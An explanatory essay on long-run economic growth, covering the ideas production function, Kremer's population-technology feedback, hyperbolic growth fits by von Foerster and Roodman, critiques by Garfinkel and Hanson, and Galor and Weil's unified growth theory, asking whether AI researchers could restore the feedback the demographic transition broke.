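# Would AI restore the feedback between ideas and growth that the demographic transition broke?

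## How ideas and population set the pace of growth

Growth economists attribute much of the long-run rise in living standards to new ideas, such as better seeds, engines, vaccines, software and ways of running a factory. People find these ideas, so the number of people looking for them affects how fast an economy grows. For most of history, better technology also increased the population by feeding more people. This second link broke when rising income stopped producing faster population growth, in the late nineteenth century in Europe and by the 1960s for the world as a whole. Some economists now argue that AI could replace this link, since a richer economy can build more machine researchers even if its people have fewer children.

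US income per person has grown at a steady rate of around 2% a year for the past 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek call constant exponential growth "a recent historical anomaly", since world growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration. A theory of growth has to explain both the steady growth and the acceleration before it.

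### Why one invention serves everyone

Most goods are rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A surgeon, for example, can operate on only one patient at a time. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same one at once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a solution of water, minerals, salts and a little sugar that saves children from fatal dehydration. Each child needs their own water and salt, but the same recipe can be used to treat a million children.

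Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, but patents, secrecy or encryption can still keep people from using it. The profit from excluding people gives firms a reason to pay for research.

Ideas matter for growth because a design can be reused without being made again. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, imagined a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. A factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it doesn't have to design the drive again. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, the firm would have doubled every input, including design time, and tripled its original output of storage. Economists call this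 increasing returns to scale.

The number of inventors matters so much because ideas lead to increasing returns. A computer makes one worker more productive, while the first spreadsheet program can make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. Adding car workers produces more cars but not more cars per worker, so it does not by itself make anyone richer. Adding researchers produces more ideas, each of which can raise everyone's income.

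However, a large population is not enough to produce growth in Romer's model, where growth depends on the stock of human capital, meaning the skills people gain from education and training. Jones also points out that Luxembourg does not rely only on the inventions of its own few researchers, because ideas cross borders. Growth therefore depends on the effective research effort of all the countries that create ideas.

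### The ideas production function

The rule for how fast technology improves is the ideas production function:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. In the simplest version, if A doubles, each worker produces twice as much. The term dA/dt is the amount by which A rises in a year, and L is research effort, which in a world without machine researchers means the number of people doing research, adjusted for skill. (Economists often add a constant, which disappears with a suitable choice of units.)

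The exponent λ measures how the flow of new ideas changes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. At 0.75, doubling their number raises the flow by only about 68%.

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ / A^β. More research effort raises this rate, and if β is positive, each advance in technology lowers it. If β = 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same absolute amount to A each year. Raising A from 100 to 102 is 2% growth, but later raising it from 200 to 202 is only 1%. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers find new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage rate constant. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. Some papers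 use φ = 1 − β, so β = 3 is equivalent to φ = −2. Measured values of β vary widely between industries but are nearly always positive.

Suppose L never changes, population and research effort stay constant, and λ = 1. Units are chosen so that technology, A, starts at 1, and it initially grows by 2% a year. The economy then grows in step with A, and β determines how its growth rate changes over time. The table shows how long each doubling takes.

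| Size of the economy | β = 1: growth fades | β = 0: constant 2% growth | β = −1: growth explodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 50 years | 35 years | 25 years |
| from 2 to 4 | 100 years | 35 years | 12.5 years |
| from 4 to 8 | 200 years | 35 years | 6.3 years |
| from 8 to 16 | 400 years | 35 years | 3.1 years |
| from 16 to 32 | 800 years | 35 years | 1.6 years |

If β is above 0, the economy grows without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling. If β is exactly 0, growth is exponential, with the economy growing by the same percentage every year. If β is below 0, each advance makes the next proportional advance easier, so the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, for example from 2% at size 1 to 4% at size 2 and 64% at size 32. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to AI software and distinguish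 growth that fizzles out, a "knife-edge" of constant growth, and self-sustaining acceleration.

The doubling times in the last column halve at every step and their sum never exceeds 50 years, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into half a century. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, if extrapolated literally, is called explosive, or hyperbolic. Accelerating (superexponential) growth is the broader term for any growth whose percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number in one year and triple in the next. If the multiple keeps rising by one each year, the growth in robots accelerates forever, but their number is finite on every date.

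A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which no economy can do, so growth must depart from the curve before then. In the best-known example, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy recounts, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus. In 1960 they projected infinitely many people in 2026, though they were evidently joking about the date. In 2026, women worldwide are probably having too few children to keep the population constant. The curve had described the past fairly well, but the relationship behind it changed. Cunningham and colleagues allow that the same could happen with AI, since the strength of a feedback can change and a scarce input can end an acceleration.

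If β is positive, growth should fade when research effort L is constant, yet US income per person grew at about 2% a year for 150 years. The usual explanation is that L was growing. Growth stays constant if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when technology grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. For example, 2% annual growth in the number of researchers produces 2% annual growth in technology if λ = 1 and β = 1, but only 1% if β = 2. The balance also corrects itself. If technology grows faster than this rate, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows to compensate, and growth slows until it returns to that rate.

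In semi-endogenous growth theory, long-run growth in income per person is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so growth eventually depends on population growth.

### Level effects, growth effects and total output

Total output can grow without output per person growing. If a country's million people each produce $1,000 of goods a year, total output is $1 billion. If the population doubles and nothing else changes, total output doubles to $2 billion, but nobody is richer. If better technology doubles what each person produces instead, total output also reaches $2 billion, but everyone has twice as much. When both grow, their growth rates roughly add, so 1% growth in population and 2% growth in output per person raise total output by about 3%.

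For most of history, total output grew mainly because there were more people. In the last century or so, Open Philanthropy notes, this pattern has reversed, as women have had fewer children and living standards have risen for many. Output per person is the better guide to how well people live, but total output determines how much research an economy can fund. A feedback loop through research would also show up in total output even if the gains went into more people or machines rather than higher incomes.

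The other distinction is between a level effect, which makes the economy larger by a fixed percentage, and a growth effect, which makes it grow faster permanently. If income per person starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, it reaches 200 after 35 years and 724 after a century. An invention that makes everyone 10% more productive and then has no further effect would raise those figures to 220 and 797, keeping income 10% higher throughout. A change that raises the growth rate from 2% to 3% would raise them to 281 and 1,922.

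A one-time gain and a permanent rise in the growth rate are hard to tell apart at first. If a one-time gain of 10% spreads through the economy over ten years, growth runs at nearly 3% throughout that decade, as it would with a permanent rise, and then falls back to 2%.

Schooling is the standard example of a level effect. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years make a researcher about 2.7 times as productive as one with no schooling. But people can spend only a limited number of years learning, and their skills are lost when they die. More schooling can therefore speed up growth only while the average number of years is rising.

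Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that, in models of this type, a change in the size of the population generally alters either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income, depending on β. In the β = 0 column of the table, doubling L permanently raises growth from 2% to 4%. In the β = 1 column, doubling L also raises growth to 4% at first, but growth then fades, and technology approaches twice the level it would otherwise have had.

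### The demographic transition

The demographic transition is the fall in death rates and then in birth rates, after which richer societies no longer have faster population growth. Before it, both rates were high, often above 40 per 1,000 people a year, and populations grew very slowly. Better food supplies and sanitation then cut deaths, starting in north-western Europe in the late eighteenth century. Births stayed high for several generations, so populations surged. Northern Europeans began having smaller families in the late nineteenth century, and most of the world has since followed, often much faster. The causes are still disputed but probably include urban life, the cost of educating children, and women's schooling and paid work. In many countries births have since fallen below replacement, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population constant over the long run.

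Few signs suggest that the decline will reverse by itself. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), judge that global fertility is likely below replacement as of 2026, for the first time. Of the 236 countries in their data, 219 have a downward trend of their own, and none of those trends is levelling off. Their paper projects that world population will peak in 2056, three decades before the United Nations' date, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Forecasts that far out are uncertain, but Geruso and Spears (2026) find in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that where the number of children per woman over a lifetime has fallen low, it has not rebounded.

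In the ideas production function, a shrinking population is worse for growth than a constant one. A constant population keeps adding ideas, though more and more slowly. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that if the population falls steadily, living standards level off, even if β is 0.

The transition also removed a feedback that could outweigh a positive β. Before it, L grew with technology, because better technology fed more people and some of them had ideas. Michael Kremer modelled this link formally in 1993. Under the formula, growth accelerates whenever a 1% rise in technology brings more than a β/λ% rise in research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5%, so an economy that would slow down with a fixed number of researchers speeds up if that number grows in proportion to its technology. After the transition, higher output no longer brought more people.

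Output still buys machines. Trammell and Korinek stress that capital accumulates with output and labour does not, but for now machines mostly complement workers, so labour, the scarcer of the two, holds growth back. Laboratories and computers have made researchers more productive without removing the need for them. If AI could do the research itself, higher output could pay for more research effort directly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) weighs this feedback, among others, against diminishing returns. The question is whether an input that output can buy can take the place people held in the feedback between ideas and growth, and whether it would grow fast enough to exceed the β/λ threshold.

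## Did people and ideas speed each other up before the 1960s?

In a farming economy, better technology feeds more people, but land limits how many more. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this limit with the idea that more people produce more technology, and tested the resulting model on estimates of world population going back a million years. Economists still disagree about whether this feedback made growth accelerate. A modest change to the model removes the acceleration, and most of the old population figures are guesses.

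### Kremer's model

People work with technology A on a fixed amount of land, and output is A · p^(1−s), where p is population and s is land's share of income. If s is 1/3 and the population doubles, each worker has half as much land. Output then rises by only 59%, and output per person, A / p^s, falls by about 21%.

Kremer then adopts Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. This level can be above bare survival. In the simple version, population adjusts at once, so better technology increases the population and leaves income per person at that level. A 1% improvement in technology raises the population by about 1/s percent. With s = 1/3, a 10% improvement supports 33% more people, and a doubling supports eight times as many.

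Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Since everyone can use the same invention, doubling the population doubles the speed at which everyone's technology improves. In the simplest version, ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

The population growth rate follows the technology growth rate, so it is also proportional to population. If 100 million people increase by 0.1% a year, 200 million will increase by 0.2% and 400 million by 0.4%. Growth is therefore explosive, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before.

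The prediction applies to the world as a whole or to an isolated region, but not to single countries, because they can use each other's ideas.

### When the loop accelerates

If ideas do get harder to find, technology grows at the rate p / A^β. Because income per person stays fixed, A rises in step with p^s, so A^β rises in step with p^(sβ). Substituting this gives the central result:

growth rate of population ∝ p^(1−sβ)

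A larger population has more inventors, which raises growth. But feeding it took better technology, and ideas get harder to find as technology improves. A 1% rise in technology supports 1/s% more people, while keeping technology growing at the same rate takes β% more people, so growth accelerates only if sβ is below 1. This is the β/λ threshold again, with λ = 1. If sβ equals 1, the population grows by the same percentage every year. If sβ is above 1, growth slows down, even though each invention still feeds more people and each extra person still adds inventions.

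The table gives the exponent for two values of land's share and, in brackets, how much the population's growth rate changes when the population doubles.

| Diminishing returns to research | Land's share s = 1/3 | Land's share s = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1 (+100%) | 1 (+100%) |
| β = 1 | 0.67 (+59%) | 0.90 (+87%) |
| β = 3.1 | −0.03 (−2%) | 0.69 (+61%) |

Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 from US data since 1930. With that value and a land share, s, of 1/3, Kremer's loop produces almost constant exponential growth that slows very slightly. So nonrival ideas and a Malthusian population are not enough to make growth explode. β also had to be below 1/s, which is 3 if land's share was 1/3 and 10 if it was 1/10.

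Land's share therefore matters a great deal. Kremer calls 1/3 a generous estimate, since landlords usually took less than half the crop from sharecroppers and even very poor economies had work outside farming. If tools, animals and buildings accumulate along with output, land's share is lower still, and Kremer uses 0.1 as an example. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) analyses a broader model in which capital, education and population all grow with output and only natural resources stay fixed, with a share of 0.1. That economy cannot settle at a constant size unless β is 10 or more, which is the same condition on sβ. Roodman also recalculated the modern β with research measured in money instead of skilled labour and got about 4, still far below 10.

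The other uncertainty is whether a β estimated from a century of organised American research applies to ploughs and irrigation. Nobody has measured β directly for the farming era, and the only evidence comes from how fast the population grew.

### The population record

Kremer assembled 38 estimates of world population, from 1 million BC to 1990. If β was 0, growth per billion people should be the same at every date. The last column of the table gives this ratio for some of his dates.

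| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139% | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.189% | 0.71 |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.028% | −0.08 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.575% | 0.64 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.823% | 0.72 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015% | 0.67 |
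| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.810% | 0.41 |

The prediction fits closely from 1000 to 1950, when population rose about 9.5 times and its growth rate about 9.7 times. Events such as the Black Death in the fourteenth century interrupted this pattern, but growth later returned to its earlier relationship with population. The fit is poor before 1000. Between 5000 BC and AD 1, population rose 34-fold, while its growth rate rose by only two-thirds.

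Across all the dates, Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and that population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. The 92% overstates how well the model fits, because the twentieth century, with by far the largest populations and the fastest growth, dominates the calculation. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, population explained 62%.

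He also estimated the exponent from the data. His four estimates range from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960, and he warned that they were imprecise. An exponent near 1 is hard to combine with a high β. If β was 3.1 and land's share 1/3, λ must have been about 2, so that doubling the population quadrupled the flow of ideas. Kremer reconciled the farming era with modern growth by setting β = 0.6 and λ = 1.2. A λ somewhat above 1 is possible, since people in larger populations can specialise more and meet more people with ideas, but 2 seems high.

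The relationship failed after 1960. By 1980 population was 47% larger but growing more slowly. Kremer explained this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. If land's share is 1/3 and technology improves by 1% a year, population must grow 3% a year to keep income per person from rising. World population growth peaked at only 2.1%, in 1968, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical companion to his paper. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. In this account the loop ended because it had sped up so much. But Kremer assumed that births fall at high incomes, citing evidence and other people's theories, rather than deriving it from his model.

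The population series alone also cannot show that people caused the acceleration. Technology might have accelerated on its own, with each invention making the next one easier, however many inventors there were. Kremer showed that this would fit the old data if β were about −3, meaning that each doubling of technology multiplied its growth rate by about eight. But technology doubled after the Second World War, and its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

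### Regions that the sea cut off

Comparing populations that could not share ideas is a better test of whether population size mattered. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumed that the regions started with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions.

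By 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas, regions that had long been isolated from each other differed widely in technology and population density. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, with 0.36 people per square kilometre. Australia was populated by hunter-gatherers, with 0.026 people per square kilometre. Tasmanians lacked several Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

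Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

This is probably the best evidence for the link from people to ideas, because it needs only a ranking and not exact population figures for remote dates. But there are only five observations, and although the odds rule out chance, they don't rule out other causes that increase with land area, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's model also gets the size of the differences in density wrong. When he set it to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, it gave the Americas about a sixth of their actual density, which he thought might be due to differences in land quality or in the date of separation. The comparison also tests only half of the loop's strength,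 because it suggests that λ was well above 0, but an exponent of 1 − sβ could still have been close to 0.

### Following the curve to infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot noticed before Kremer that population growth had risen with population. Their 1960 paper, *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. They were electrical engineers and had no economic theory of the process. They supposed that people who can communicate form coalitions against nature, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster.

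Their curve reached infinity at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster picked the day because it was his birthday. The day has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The formula stayed fairly close to the actual population for about three decades after publication. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, when the actual number was 5.3 billion. For the start of 2020 it gives about 27 billion.

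The engineers did not expect the population to become infinite. They wanted birth control, and proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the average family at just over two children. The world average fell without one, from about five children per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. As Cohen says, the curve did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

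Roodman brought the exercise up to date with better statistics. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it a better guide than population to the capacity to innovate. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of output = a · Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, a and δ are constants, and B is the scale effect, which determines how strongly growth rises with size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is positive, output can reach infinity at a finite date. Earlier work had added random errors to a smooth curve. In Roodman's model every shock changes the path from then on, so a plague or an early invention can move the take-off by centuries. In one of 20 simulated histories, output exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000.

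Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A doubling of world output therefore raised the size-dependent part of the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, the median date of explosion was 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Raising or lowering all the ancient figures together by their assumed uncertainty moved the date only to 2043 or 2050. The same method with population instead of output gave 2175, probably because the model had to fit the fall in births.

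In Kremer's farming economy, output and population rise together, so B corresponds to 1 − sβ. A B of 0.55 would put sβ at about 0.45, well within the range where growth accelerates. This conversion is rough because Roodman's data include two centuries in which output grew faster than population.

His model also fits those two centuries worst. When Roodman fitted it only to the years up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated paths. The model similarly underestimated output in 1870 and 1913, even after he added the earlier observations, and it has overestimated growth since 1990. The industrial revolution was therefore too sudden, and recent growth too slow, to be ordinary noise around a smooth acceleration. Roodman does not take 2047 literally. He thinks that output could increase enormously, or that the economy could destroy a resource it needs and collapse.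 He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

### How much the old figures can show

Roodman's test of the ancient figures covers only errors that all go in one direction, not the possibility that the figures are too poor to show the shape of growth at all. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that they are too poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also found little sign of hyperbolic growth in archaeological data that economists had not used before.

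Growth accelerated around the industrial revolution, but researchers disagree about whether this continued a trend thousands of years old or was a one-time change from slow to fast growth. Only data from before the change can settle this, and Garfinkel found that a one-time change fits at least as well as a long trend. When he fitted the growth formula to Kremer's main source up to 1700, the exponent on population was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which means plain exponential growth, and the −0.03 implied by a β of 3.1 and a land share of 1/3. It excludes the exponent of 1 that Kremer's simple model predicts. Garfinkel puts little weight on this result because he distrusts the data. He adds that, with a more recent estimate of a key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth.

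The early record is fragile because whether population growth sped up depends on the estimate for AD 1. Kremer's main series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. But the demographer John Durand's estimates, recorded in Kremer's appendix, are about 300 million in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500. With those figures and the same starting point, growth slowed from 0.043% a year before AD 1 to 0.035% after it.

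Kremer had considered measurement error. If errors are random, an estimate that is too low for one date makes later growth look too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. That would work against his theory, but he still found support for it. He also argued that the historians who made the estimates had a different theory in mind, in which population jumped after a great invention and then levelled off. Both points have some force, but they do not help much when a single guess about AD 1 can reverse the trend for eleven thousand years.

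Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, including that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he thought that dropping them removed only one piece of evidence for steady acceleration, and also one of the main pieces against it, since growth in that period looks slow for a hyperbolic curve. The remaining data show a clear acceleration over very long spans and another after 1500, when the data are better. A model with separate phases needs more adjustable numbers to describe the same history. With little data left, Christiano gave more credence to the simpler theory of steady acceleration.

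Garfinkel answered that the growth after 1500 cannot show which account is right, since a change that took a few centuries would also look like acceleration while it was happening. Potatoes and maize from the Americas spread through the Old World in this period and probably caused much of the population growth, so the period is a poor guide to how growth normally happens.

Roodman objected that part of Garfinkel's essay tests whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), when any B above 0 produces explosive growth. Roodman's own estimate of B was only about 0.5. He also said that nobody can judge which curve fits better without stating how random shocks behave, because every curve fits if the error term is loose enough. Garfinkel accepted both points. The first somewhat weakens his case, since his range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes substantial positive exponents as well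 as zero.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko and a co-author have since fitted population data from 10,000 BC to 2023, and their result lies between the two positions. Population first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years. The growth rate then gradually rose, and growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. They attribute this last change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. Their early population figures are open to the same doubts as those in other studies.

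### A series of growth phases

Growth may have moved through phases, each with a constant rate, instead of accelerating smoothly. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes two million years of world output in three such phases. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 900 years when they lived by farming. In the industrial phase, which Hanson thought was still arriving, it would eventually double about every six years. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, but the transition to industry was slow because industry and farming helped each other.

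This model missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbolic curve missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters. An earlier version, which added four exponential curves, passed a harder test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual figure was 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold.

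Hanson noticed that each phase had grown more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another transition followed the same pattern, output would double every one to two weeks, probably starting this century. This projection is based on very few past transitions, and nothing in the model requires another. Roodman raises a more basic objection. Taken literally, Hanson's equation has every phase already present two million years ago, growing until it became large enough to notice. The equation describes growth as a function of time and does not explain why the economy at one stage should produce the next.

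Garfinkel's reasons for believing in a change of phase come from economic history, not from curves. He reports that most prominent economic historians think the industrial revolution changed how growth worked. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants, through human and animal muscle or by burning wood, which limited how much anyone could produce. In China, much of the growth between AD 200 and 1800 came from new crops, newly cleared land and better markets, not from machines. The revolution also began in Britain when China had similar technology and about 30 times as many people, which would be surprising if the number of inventors were the main cause.

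This last argument is weaker than it looks. Ideas crossed borders, so Kremer's model doesn't predict which country would take off first. Roodman's simulations show that chance alone can shift a take-off by thousands of years, and Christiano thought that Europe's technology was already unusually advanced by 1700. The point about China's sources of growth is a stronger objection. If new crops and cleared land accounted for most of that growth, population could rise for centuries without many new ideas, and the feedback between people and ideas would have been weak.

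The case for a long acceleration rests on a simple theory with a plausible mechanism, the comparison of isolated regions, and good data that begin only around 1500. The case for a one-time change rests on what historians know about how farming and industrial economies differed. Population figures from before 1500 cannot settle which is right. It seems fairly safe to say that more people produced more ideas and that better technology fed more people. It is uncertain whether these two effects together were strong enough to make growth explosive, because that depends on sβ, and we have no reliable measurement of β from the farming era.

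The dispute has limited bearing on whether growth could speed up again. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post, accepts that a history of separate phases would undermine Roodman's extrapolation, but argues that growth could still move to a faster phase. The theoretical argument that automation could speed up growth would also survive, though with less historical support. Garfinkel partly agrees. He thinks that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

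Christiano complained that Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, education, finance, law and attitudes to progress, makes a sudden change harder to explain, because there is no obvious reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel replied with the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain, in which trade raised wages, and high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Higher wages and trade also led more workers to learn to read and count, and those workers could improve the machines. But Garfinkel admitted that he found such chains of causes unsatisfying, and that something about the timing remained mysterious.

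## Unified growth theory's three regimes and what moves an economy between them

Kremer assumed that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, so his model doesn't explain why the population loop ended. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000), the economists Oded Galor and David Weil tried to derive the fall in births from parents' choices. Their single model takes an economy from stagnation through takeoff to rising incomes and small families. The paper is a founding work of unified growth theory, which tries to explain the whole history of growth with one set of assumptions.

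In unified growth theory, rapid technological change makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each of them for longer. There is fairly good evidence that parents make this trade-off, but it is much less clear that it started modern growth, because growth in Britain sped up well before schooling did.

### The three regimes

Galor and Weil define the regimes by how income per person changes and by whether higher income brings faster or slower population growth. The table's last column gives the share of Western Europe's output growth that went into a larger population.

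| Regime | Income per person | Effect of higher income on population growth | Share of output growth absorbed by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | roughly constant | faster | all of it (500–1500) |
| Post-Malthusian | rising slowly | faster | two-thirds (1500–1820), then 40% (1820–1870) |
| Modern growth | rising steadily | slower | 20% (1929–1990) |

In the middle regime, income per person rose, but population growth absorbed most of the growth in output. European output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700, and income per person by only 0.1%. Between 1700 and 1820, both rates doubled, to 0.6% and 0.2%. Incomes could keep rising only because output growth kept speeding up.

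Deaths fell first. By the 1840s, life expectancy at birth had reached 40 in both England and France, up from 33 and 25 a century earlier. In most of Western Europe births initially rose, mainly because more people could afford to marry. They peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, then fell quickly. In England, annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell 29% in thirty years, from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

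Schooling rose over the same period. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of school. Those born between 1852 and 1856 averaged 5.2 years, and those born between 1897 and 1906 averaged 9.1.

Galor (2004), in *From Stagnation to Growth*, dates the fall in population growth in Latin America and Asia to the 1970s, a century after Western Europe's. In Africa, population growth was still rising at the end of the twentieth century.

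### How parents choose

In the model, adults divide their time between work and raising children. They care about their own consumption and about the total income their children will be able to earn. They can raise that total by having more children or by having better educated ones, and both take time:

n = t / (q + e)

Here n is the number of children per adult, t is the share of the adult's time spent on children, q is the share each child needs regardless of schooling, and e is the extra share spent on each child's schooling. Each child has only one parent in the model, so n = 1 keeps the population constant.

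Poor parents must first earn enough to survive, and t is the share of their time left for children. If survival takes 90% of what they could earn by working all the time, they can spend 10% of their time on children. If their earning power then rises by 6%, survival takes only about 85% of it, and t rises to about 15%. This is Malthus's link between income and population. It holds only up to a certain income, above which parents spend a fixed share of their time on children, so higher income alone never reduces the number of children.

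Income doesn't affect the choice between having more children and schooling them either. Suppose t is 15%, any child needs 10%, and schooling takes another 5%. An adult can average 1.5 unschooled children or have one schooled child. Schooling is worth it only if a schooled child will earn more than 1.5 times as much as an unschooled one. Parents who are twice as rich face the same comparison.

The speed of technological change affects the return to schooling. Galor and Weil took this idea from Theodore Schultz, an economist who studied traditional farming. Children can learn methods that stay the same for generations by watching their parents, so schooling adds little. When methods keep changing, what the parents know goes out of date, and people who can judge new methods for themselves have an advantage. In support, Galor and Weil cite research on India's Green Revolution, which found that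 new crop varieties raised the return to schooling and that more children enrolled.

In the example, if schooling raises earnings by 30% when technology is almost still, parents choose 1.5 unschooled children. If it raises them by 60% when technology changes fast, they choose one schooled child. With smaller amounts of schooling also possible, an economy could pass through the regimes like this:

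| Regime | Time for children (t) | Time per child (q + e) | Children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Post-Malthusian | 15% | 12% | 1.25 |
| Modern growth | 15% | 15% | 1 |

Faster technological change raises parents' earning power, which allows them to have more children, but it also makes schooling more worthwhile, which leads them to have fewer. The first effect is stronger in the middle regime, so population growth rises. Once parents' income is high enough that the share of time they spend raising children stops rising, only the second effect remains, and births fall.

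Incomes rose during the historical post-Malthusian period, and Galor and Weil define the regime partly by that rise. In their model, however, measured income per person stays at subsistence until the regime ends, because parents use all their extra earning power to spend more time with their children. Galor and Weil call this an artefact of assuming that raising children takes only parental time. If parents paid for schools, the spending would count as output and measured income would rise.

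### Why stagnation ends without an outside shock

In the model, technology improves faster when the population is larger and when people have more schooling. It still improves, though slowly, if nobody goes to school. Below a certain speed of technological change, parents choose no schooling for their children.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without schooling technology improves by 1% per generation for every 100 million people. Schooling adds 3 percentage points to that rate, and parents choose it only when technology improves by more than 5% per generation.

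With 100 million people and no schooling, technology improves by 1% per generation. Even if everyone went to school, it would improve by only 4%, so the next generation of parents would stop paying for schooling and the economy would return to stagnation. With 400 million people, the economy has two possible states. Technology improves by 4% without schooling, which is too slow for parents to choose it, and by 7% with schooling, which is fast enough for them to keep choosing it. An economy that starts without schooling therefore stays without it. With 600 million people, technology improves by 6% even without schooling, so parents begin to choose it and the stagnant state disappears. Schooling then speeds up technology further, which makes more schooling worthwhile.

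The population grows from 100 million to 600 million without an outside push, because each small improvement in technology feeds a few more people. Before the threshold, income would be flat and schooling would be zero. Only technological change and population growth would gradually speed up. In the range where both states are possible, a lucky burst of invention could start growth early. Galor and Weil mention this possibility but don't pursue it.

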